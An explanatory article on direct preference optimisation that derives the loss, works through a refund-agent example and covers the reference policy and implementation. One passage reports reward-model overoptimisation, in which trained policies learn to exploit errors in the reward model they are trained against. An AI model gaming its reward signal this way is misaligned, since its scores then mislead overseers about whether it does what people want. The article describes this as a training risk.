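# Direct preference optimisation: the loss, the reference policy and its use in sequential decision tasks

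## Background: policies, pairwise comparisons and decision tasks

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a machine-learning model from pairs of options in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It needs only one loss function, of a kind common in classification. Earlier methods first fitted a separate model to score the options, then trained the main model to earn higher scores by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, and the developers of several well-known chat models, including Meta's Llama 3, adopted it or a variant.

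Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Most people can pick the better of two summaries more easily than they can write an excellent one. Imitation also copies faults. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A language model should know about the misconception, but a model that faithfully imitated human writing would assert it in about half of its answers on the subject. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a comparison also carries information about what to avoid.

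### States, actions and the refund example

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state is the situation in which an agent has to act, and an action is something it can do there. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task.

Take a customer-service agent built on a language model. A customer writes to ask for a refund. The state is that message, together with the shop's instructions to the agent, and three actions are open:

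| Action | What the agent does | Probability before preference training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refunds the money at once | 0.6 |
| B | Looks up the order first | 0.3 |
| C | Escalates to a person | 0.1 |

Each of these actions is itself a piece of text, such as a command to the order database. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factorisation. The 0.3 for action B is therefore the probability of the complete look-up command.

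Training on chat replies usually treats each reply as a single action. The prompt is the state, and one score covers the whole reply. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model just wrote. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit. The "context" is the state, and the best action depends on it.

In a Markov decision process, by contrast, an action changes what comes next, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent refunds at once, the case is over. If it looks up the order, it reaches a new state in which it can see the purchase record, and it must choose again. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is then a product of three kinds of term. For a trajectory with two actions it is

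$$\Pr(\tau) = \mu(s_1)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\;P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\;\pi(a_2 \mid s_2)$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of the starting state, and $P$ gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and action. Each further step adds one factor of $P$ and one of $\pi$. For the trajectory "look up, find a valid purchase, refund", the product contains the policy's probability of looking up the record (0.3), the chance that the record shows a valid purchase, and the policy's probability of then refunding. Training can change only the first and last of these factors, because the environment determines the middle one.

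Whether a task is a bandit problem or a sequential one depends partly on how it is modelled. One can treat a single chat reply as a Markov decision process in which every token is an action and the state is the text so far. One can also treat the refund request as a bandit problem, by asking a judge to compare A with B and account for everything that might follow in one verdict. DPO in its original form belongs to the bandit setting. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, its formulas use prompts and complete responses rather than states and actions. Anyone who applies it to a sequential task must therefore decide whether to compare actions in a state, stretches of behaviour (segments) or whole trajectories.

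### Value, Q-value and advantage

A reward is a number that measures how good a step was, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards from some point onwards. Many reinforcement-learning systems multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that nearer rewards count for more. Chat training almost always sets $\gamma$ to 1, because the score is for the whole reply. Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again for agents that call tools, run code and browse the web, since their steps are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

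The Q-value of an action is the return to expect after taking it and then following the policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The value of a state is the average Q-value of the actions that the policy takes there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

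$$\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Looking up an order gives the customer nothing at that moment, so its immediate reward may be zero or slightly negative. Its Q-value can still be the highest of the three actions, because it leads to a state in which the agent knows whether the purchase was genuine. Advantages average to zero under the policy that defines them, so if refunding at once has a negative advantage, at least one of the other two actions must have a positive one. One account of how people judge behaviour in control tasks uses regret, which is the negative of advantage.

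### From comparisons to scores

Preference data record which of two options a judge preferred, but contain no rewards. Suppose the shop shows its staff the refund request with actions A and B side by side, and they prefer B in 80% of the comparisons. Turning such percentages into scores requires an assumption about how scores determine choices, and nearly all work on DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ to $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Under this model, an 80% preference for B means that B has four times the strength of A, because $4/(4 + 1) = 0.8$.

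It is more convenient to work with scores that can take any value, positive or negative. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ turns the formula into

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, gives $1/(1 + 0.25)$, or 80%, and a gap of −1.386 gives 20%. The labels in the refund example therefore correspond to a score for B that is 1.386 higher than the score for A. They determine only this gap, not the individual scores, because adding ten points to every option in a state leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

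The model makes strong assumptions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of its limits: it doesn't allow ties; it combines every quality, including speed, courtesy and protection against fraud, into one score; an option's score stays the same whatever the alternatives are; and it assumes that preferences are transitive, which human preferences need not be. If B beats A 80% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, the score gaps add up to 2.773, so the model predicts that B will beat C in about 94% of comparisons, even if no one has ever compared them. The model also doesn't distinguish between reasons for disagreement. The fitted gap is 1.386 whether the 20% who prefer an immediate refund misread the case or hold a considered view that customers deserve trust.

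In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun (2024) asks why the Bradley-Terry model, which came from matching players in games, should suit the training of language models. Sun gives theoretical support for using it but argues that it is not a necessary choice, since a scoring model only has to rank options in the right order. The right order is enough to identify the best action. But the usual training objective weighs the score against a penalty for changing the policy, so how much probability to move towards that action also depends on the size of the gap between scores.

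### Imitation and distance from a reference policy

Preference training rarely starts from nothing. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given outputs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations. When the outputs are actions, the same procedure goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Every demonstration pulls with equal weight, good or bad. If the shop's staff refunded at once in 60% of past cases like this one, looked up the order in 30% and escalated in 10%, a perfectly cloned agent would have the probabilities in the table above.

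A frozen copy of the model at this stage normally serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, against which later training measures every change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

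The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It depends on where the probability moves as well as how much moves. Shifting 0.3 from A to B in the refund example gives the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and a divergence of 0.208. Shifting the same 0.3 from A to C gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and a divergence of 0.347, because C was rare under the reference policy. If the new policy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, the divergence is infinite. The order of the two policies in the formula matters because, in this direction, the divergence is most sensitive to new behaviour that the reference policy would hardly ever produce.

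### The pipeline that DPO shortened

DPO simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The modern form of RLHF dates to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of short stretches of play, so it was used for sequential tasks before chat. The version that became standard for language models, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, has three stages.

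1. **Fine-tune.** Developers train the model on demonstrations, about 10,000 of them in the standard recipe that Lambert describes. The result becomes the reference policy.
2. **Fit a reward model.** The fine-tuned model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts at this stage with four to nine answers each, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The preferred member of a pair is the "chosen" response, $y_c$, and the other is the "rejected" response, $y_r$. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers to a prompt $x$ by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss $-\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$, averaged over all pairs.
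3. **Run reinforcement learning.** The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score while a penalty holds the policy near the reference.

The third stage maximises

$$\bar{r}(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\bar{r}(\pi)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to the prompts in the dataset, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov and colleagues. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

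The first of these dangers is well documented. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one of the models. Early in training, both models' scores showed similar improvement in the policies. At high scores, the model used in training rated the policies higher than the held-out model did, because the policies had learned to exploit errors specific to the training model.

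The third stage commonly uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage, which it estimates with a learned value model, and clips the objective to discourage large changes in a single update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no value model, because it samples several outputs for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Both are online methods, meaning that they learn from outputs the policy generates during training, which takes a lot of compute. PPO also requires holding four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model).

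In a sequential task the penalty applies at every step, which changes what an action is worth. The symbol $Q^*(s,a)$ stands for the expected future reward after taking an action and then acting optimally, net of the penalties that later steps incur for leaving the reference policy. The current step's own reference term stays out of $Q^*$. It enters the value of the state instead:

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^*(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \right\}$$

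The advantage is still the difference between the two, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$.

DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model of the second stage and the penalised objective of the third, but merges the two stages into one loss on the policy. Training needs only the policy, the frozen reference and a fixed set of pairs, with no sampling. For the refund agent, those pairs all share one state. B is chosen over A in four out of five pairs, and A over B in the rest. Action C appears in none.

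## Deriving the loss and computing it by hand

The DPO loss follows from the penalised objective and the Bradley–Terry model in a few lines of algebra. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the derivation for prompts and replies, but it works the same way for any choice made in a state. Let $s$ stand for the prompt or state, $a$ for the reply or action, and $a_c$ and $a_r$ for the chosen and rejected members of a pair.

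### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose someone has already supplied a reward function $r(s,a)$, and look at one state at a time. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own actions, so the reward and the penalty fit inside a single expectation:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ then moves the reward into the denominator:

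$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. Their sum is the partition function:

$$Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Dividing the denominator by $Z(s)$ gives a proper distribution. Call it $\pi^*$:

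$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(s)$. $Z(s)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$ (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the true scores $r$ in the refund example were 0 for refunding at once (A), 1.386 for looking up the order (B) and 0.693 for escalating (C), with $\beta = 0.5$. The multipliers are then 1, 16 and 4, which turn the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.6, 4.8 and 0.4. These add up to $Z = 5.8$, and dividing by 5.8 gives the new probabilities 0.103, 0.828 and 0.069.

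We assume here that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference gives every action some probability. An action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. We also assume that the policy can take any distribution in any state, independently of what it does in other states. Researchers call such a policy tabular, because it is like a table with a free entry for every state and action. A neural network isn't tabular, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and reply, so changing its behaviour on one prompt changes its behaviour on others.

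The formula for $\pi^*$ was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(s)$ is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible outputs of 50 tokens.

### Solving for the reward

DPO avoids that sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$$

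A reward function determines its optimal policy, and this equation shows that an optimal policy also determines its reward function, apart from a term that is the same for every action in a given state. The first term on the right, the implicit reward, is positive for actions that the policy makes more likely than the reference does, and negative for actions it makes less likely.

The leftover term, $\beta \log Z$, is the highest value that the penalised objective can reach in the state, so it is the value $V^*(s)$ of a one-step task. The implicit reward of an action under the optimal policy is therefore its reward minus the value of the state, which is its advantage. In the refund example, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.879, and the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.879, 0.507 and −0.186.

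### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model is the next assumption. Substituting the expression for the reward into it gives

$$P(a_c \succ a_r \mid s) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_c\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_c\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_r\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_r\mid s)} - \beta\log Z(s)\right)$$

The two $Z$ terms cancel because both options belong to the same state, which removes the intractable sum. If we paired a good answer to a refund request with a bad answer to a delivery complaint, an intractable difference between two partition functions would remain.

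The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training looks for the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable, on the assumption that each label is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry model. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability and averaging over the dataset gives the DPO loss:

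$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a_c,a_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_c\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_c\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_r\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_r\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. The loss is the same as the one for fitting a reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the score from a separate network. It also extends to rankings of more than two options. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. All the options share one state, so $Z$ cancels from every choice.

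Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation hides a further assumption, namely that the optimal policy gives the chosen option more probability than the rejected one. They start from a correct equation:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a_c\mid s)}{\pi^*(a_r\mid s)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_c\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_r\mid s)} + \frac{r(s,a_c)-r(s,a_r)}{\beta}$$

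If the reference favours the rejected option strongly enough, the optimal policy favours it as well. In the refund example at $\beta = 0.5$, looking up the order ends up more likely than an immediate refund only if more than about 59% of judges prefer it, so a 55% majority would leave the refund ahead. The derivation still holds, because the substitution is an identity whichever option is more likely, and the same policy solves both problems. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF also leaves the rejected option ahead in such cases, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. Their equation is still useful because it shows that the option people prefer need not become the most likely one, even when training works perfectly.

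### Why the substitution loses no generality

DPO uses only rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that these can represent any preferences that an ordinary reward model can.

The proof groups reward functions into classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the state, so that $r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s)$. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences, because $f(s)$ cancels when we subtract the reward of one option from that of another (Lemma 1). They also have the same optimal policy (Lemma 2), because the extra term multiplies both $Z(s)$ and every weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ by $e^{f(s)/\beta}$, which cancels when we divide by $Z(s)$. We therefore can't use comparisons to distinguish equivalent rewards, but we don't need to distinguish them to train the policy.

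By Theorem 1, every class also contains a reward of the form DPO uses, provided $\beta$ is positive and the reference gives every option some probability. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(s)$ from any reward in the class gives this reward, which equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It stays in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the state. Each class has only one such reward. If two policies had implicit rewards that differed by $f(s)$, one policy would be the other multiplied by $e^{f(s)/\beta}$, and this factor must be 1 because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. For example, scores of 0, 1.386 and 0.693 for the three refund actions and scores of 10, 11.386 and 10.693 both reduce to −0.879, 0.507 and −0.186.

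All of this assumes a tabular policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which a less flexible policy goes wrong. Three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each probability 1/3. The policy being trained has one parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ shifts probability from $y_2$, the best response, to $y_1$, so a good method would lower $\theta$.

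Suppose that nearly all the pairs compare $y_1$ with $y_3$. Judges prefer $y_1$ in 73% of them, and DPO can reproduce that figure only by raising $\theta$. At $\beta = 1$, training ends near $\theta = 1$, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The average reward falls from 2 for the untrained policy to 1.85. More such data would not help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply of accurately labelled pairs. If most pairs had compared $y_1$ with $y_2$ instead, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and raised the average reward.

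The equivalence classes explain the failure. When a policy has fewer parameters, more reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Close to the reference, this one-parameter policy responds only to the difference between the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so two-stage RLHF would make the same small change to $\theta$ for rewards of (2, 3, 1) as for (−0.5, 0.5, 0). But judges would choose $y_1$ over $y_3$ 73% of the time under the first set of rewards and 38% of the time under the second. DPO's implicit rewards can only take the form of the second set, so when the preferences come from the first, DPO adjusts $\theta$ to fit percentages that the policy cannot reproduce.

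A one-parameter example shows that the problem can occur, but not whether it occurs in a language model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each response in the training pairs to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat preferences and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The model answered 25% of the questions correctly before preference training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The gain fits their diagnosis, but a benchmark score cannot establish that limited capacity was the cause.

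### The gradient

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows what each pair does to the policy. Write $m$ for the margin of a pair. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, then applies the chain rule. The reference is frozen, so its terms have no gradient, and the result is

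$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_c\mid s) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_r\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen option and lowers that of the rejected option. The weight is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a judge would prefer the rejected option. It is 0.5 when the implicit rewards are equal, close to 1 when the rejected option's reward is much higher, and close to 0 when the chosen option's reward is much higher. The original paper gives the correct gradient in its main text, but its appendix swaps the chosen and rejected options, which reverses the weight.

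The weight matters because a log-probability has no lower limit, so a method that pushed rejected outputs down without a weight could keep lowering its loss indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method on summarisation, and the model produced long strings of the word "when". In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a large margin.

The reference policy enters the gradient only through this weight, so it affects the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. No separate term pulls the policy back towards the reference. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* gives a small example of the consequences.

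A 2026 paper sets $\beta$ to 1 and considers a pair whose log-odds of chosen to rejected are −3 under the reference and −1 under the policy being trained. The margin is the difference between these, $-1 - (-3) = 2$, so the pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12, even though the policy still gives the rejected option 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. A weight based only on the policy's log-odds would be $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. *SimPO* (2024), a variant of DPO, drops the reference from the weight partly for this reason.

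Researchers call the loss contrastive because it scores an option only by contrast with another. The name comes from methods that train a network to recognise, for example, that two crops come from the same photograph. Their standard loss, InfoNCE, rewards the network for scoring a matching item above non-matching ones. With a single non-matching item and scores $f_+$ and $f_-$, it becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{f_+}}{e^{f_+}+e^{f_-}} = -\log\sigma(f_+ - f_-)$$

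*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) notes that the contrastive learning loss closely resembles the DPO loss. *SemPA* (2026) treats both as cases of the Plackett–Luce model and finds that they differ mainly in the score, which is a similarity between representations in contrastive learning and a log-ratio in DPO.

### The refund example at β = 0.5

The refund pairs favour B over A in 80% of cases. If $m$ now stands for the implicit reward of B minus that of A, the average loss is

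$$L(m) = -0.8\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-m)$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference. Every log-ratio is then zero, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = \ln 2 = 0.693$ regardless of the labels.

The derivative of $L$ is $\sigma(m) - 0.8$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, or $m = 1.386$. At that point the implicit rewards reproduce the judges' percentages. The loss there is 0.500 rather than zero, because a larger margin lowers the loss for the 80% but raises it for the 20%. If the judges had been unanimous, the loss would have no minimum, and training would keep widening the margin for as long as it ran.

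The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, so that difference has to reach $1.386/0.5 = 2.773$, the natural logarithm of 16. The odds of B to A must therefore be 16 times their value under the reference, rising from 0.5 to 8.

The loss determines these odds but not the probability of C, which depends on how the policy stores its probabilities. The simplest way is a table of logits, with one adjustable number $z$ for each action and probabilities proportional to $e^z$. The difference between the log-probabilities of B and A is then $z_B - z_A$, so the logit of C does not appear in the loss and never changes. Each step of gradient descent adds to $z_B$ exactly what it subtracts from $z_A$, which keeps their sum constant. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses this constant sum in a proof about how fast DPO converges.

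We can now find the end point by hand. We set the starting values of $e^z$ to the reference probabilities. Since $z_A + z_B$ is constant, the product $e^{z_A}e^{z_B}$ stays at $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, while the ratio $e^{z_B}/e^{z_A}$ must reach 8. This gives $e^{z_A} = 0.15$ and $e^{z_B} = 1.2$, while $e^{z_C}$ stays at 0.1. Dividing by their total, 1.45, gives probabilities of about 0.10 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.07 for C.

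At the first step, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_B$ is $\beta(\sigma(m) - 0.8)$, or $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.8) = -0.15$. With a learning rate of 1, $z_B$ rises by 0.15 and $z_A$ falls by 0.15.

| Point in training | A: refund | B: look up | C: escalate | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After one step | 0.535 | 0.361 | 0.104 | 0.150 | 0.651 |
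| A and B equally likely | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.105 | 0.347 | 0.604 |
| Minimum | 0.103 | 0.828 | 0.069 | 1.386 | 0.500 |

The probability of escalating rises slightly and then falls, although no pair includes it and its logit stays fixed. It changes only because the three probabilities must add up to one.

The final policy is the one that the closed-form solution gave for scores of 0, 1.386 and 0.693. For A and B, the match follows from the derivation. For C it is a coincidence, because I chose

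 a score for C halfway between the other two, and gradient descent on a table of logits always places the unmentioned action there. If the judges really thought escalating no better than an immediate refund, the optimal policy would be 0.11, 0.87 and 0.02, but DPO trained on the same pairs would still end at 0.10, 0.83 and 0.07. Only pairs that include C could correct it.

A much larger error can leave the loss unchanged. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 also makes B eight times as likely as A, so its loss is also 0.500, yet it escalates more than half of all cases. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that both options in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. Training on these pairs cannot produce such a policy in a table of logits, but it can in a neural network, because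 the network's actions share parameters.

### Computing the loss in code

For a language model, each log-probability in the loss is a sum over tokens. If the look-up command consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.3, and its log-probability is $-0.693 - 0.288 - 0.223 = -1.204$.

The sum covers only the output's tokens. The model still reads the prompt, but the sample code in Hugging Face's *Training customization* masks the prompt's tokens out of the sum. In a simple pair, scoring the prompt would make no difference, because the same amount would appear on both sides and cancel. But other text that the agent did not write, such as an order record returned by a database, can differ between the two sides, and then it would not cancel.

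*SimPO* notes that DPO does not normalise its gradients for length, so summing the token log-probabilities gives longer outputs larger updates. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes a setting that averages over tokens instead. Averaging reduces the effect of length, but it departs from the derivation, which uses the probability of the whole output.

A training step needs four numbers for each pair: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs under the policy and under the reference.

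```
function logprob(model, state, output):
    total = 0
    for each token t in output:          # skip the state's tokens
        total += log p_model(t | state, earlier tokens of output)
    return total

for each batch of (state, chosen, rejected):
    policy_c = logprob(policy, state, chosen)
    policy_r = logprob(policy, state, rejected)

    without tracking gradients:
        ref_c = logprob(reference, state, chosen)
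        ref_r = logprob(reference, state, rejected)

    reward_c = beta * (policy_c - ref_c)     # implicit rewards
    reward_r = beta * (policy_r - ref_r)
    margin   = reward_c - reward_r

    loss = mean(-log_sigmoid(margin))
    update the policy to reduce the loss
```

The reference policy never changes, so a program can compute its two log-probabilities for each preference pair once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half. The loss calculation also produces the implicit rewards and the margin, and the trainer described in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* logs their averages during training.

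The refund example is a quick test of an implementation. For a pair with B chosen, the log-probabilities are −0.189 for B and −2.269 for A under the final policy, and −1.204 and −0.511 under the reference. With `beta` at 0.5, the implicit rewards should be 0.507 and −0.879, and the margin should be 1.386. The loss should be 0.693 on the first batch of any run that starts from a copy of the reference.

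## Choosing the reference policy

The reference policy sets the starting odds between two actions, and the preferences multiply those odds by $e^{(r(s,B)-r(s,A))/\beta}$. In the refund example, with 80% agreement and $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is 16. Where the odds end up then depends on where they start:

| Reference odds of B to A | Odds after training | Share of B, if only A and B are possible | Agreement needed for B to draw level with A |
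|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 8 | 89% | 59% |
| 1:9 | 1.8 | 64% | 75% |
| 1:1000 | 0.016 | 1.6% | 97% |
| 1:1 | 16 | 94% | 50% |

Training without a reference also gives the result in the last row. In the third row, the agent looks up the order in fewer than 2% of cases, although four in five judges want it to.

The training loss does not show this. In all four rows the margin ends at 1.386 and the loss at 0.500, because both depend on the change in the odds and not on the odds themselves. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* defines a preference accuracy that also depends on this change, counting how often the policy gives the preferred option higher odds than the reference does. All four policies would score 80% on it, the best score these labels allow.

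For datasets with many options, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly describes the policy that minimises the loss as a reweighted reference policy, with more probability on options that appear more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

### The model that generated the pairs

Rafailov and colleagues use the fine-tuned model that wrote both answers in each pair as the reference. The reference therefore produces both answers fairly often, so neither is likely to start from odds of 1:1000.

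The reference policy can differ from the policy that generated the pairs, since the derivation works for any reference that gives both options some probability. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the two policies separately and cites a bound on how far DPO can fall short of the best value of the penalised objective. With the other constants fixed, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the data-generating policy covers the actions that a trained policy might take. Each policy $\pi$ that the model can represent has an average value of $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a\mid s)$ over its own actions, and $\kappa$ is the largest of these averages.

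If the shop drew its pairs from the agent's original probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), a policy that always escalates would have the largest average, and $\kappa$ would be 1/0.1, or 10. If the generating policy escalated only once in a thousand cases, $\kappa$ would be 1,000, and the same guarantee would require 100 times as many pairs. The actual refund pairs include no comparisons with escalation, and changing the reference policy would not add any, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

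A fixed reference needs little memory if the program stores its log-probabilities in advance. For 61,000 pairs, that means 122,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Many programs keep the reference model in memory instead. *SimPO* reports that removing it cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% on eight H100 processors, and notes that DPO could match the memory figure by running the reference separately. This memory saving is much smaller than Lambert's estimate of half, probably because the *SimPO* experiments trained every parameter, and the gradients and optimiser then take far more memory than a frozen copy.

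### A reference fitted to the chosen options

Teams often work with preference data that someone else collected, from a model they cannot obtain. For this case, Rafailov and colleagues advise training a reference by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen options:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_c)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi(a_c\mid s)\right]$$

Training the reference policy on the chosen options is meant to reduce the mismatch between it and the unknown policy that generated the data. An off-the-shelf model may assign low probability to both options in a pair for reasons of style or format unrelated to the preference. This training makes its outputs more like those in the dataset.

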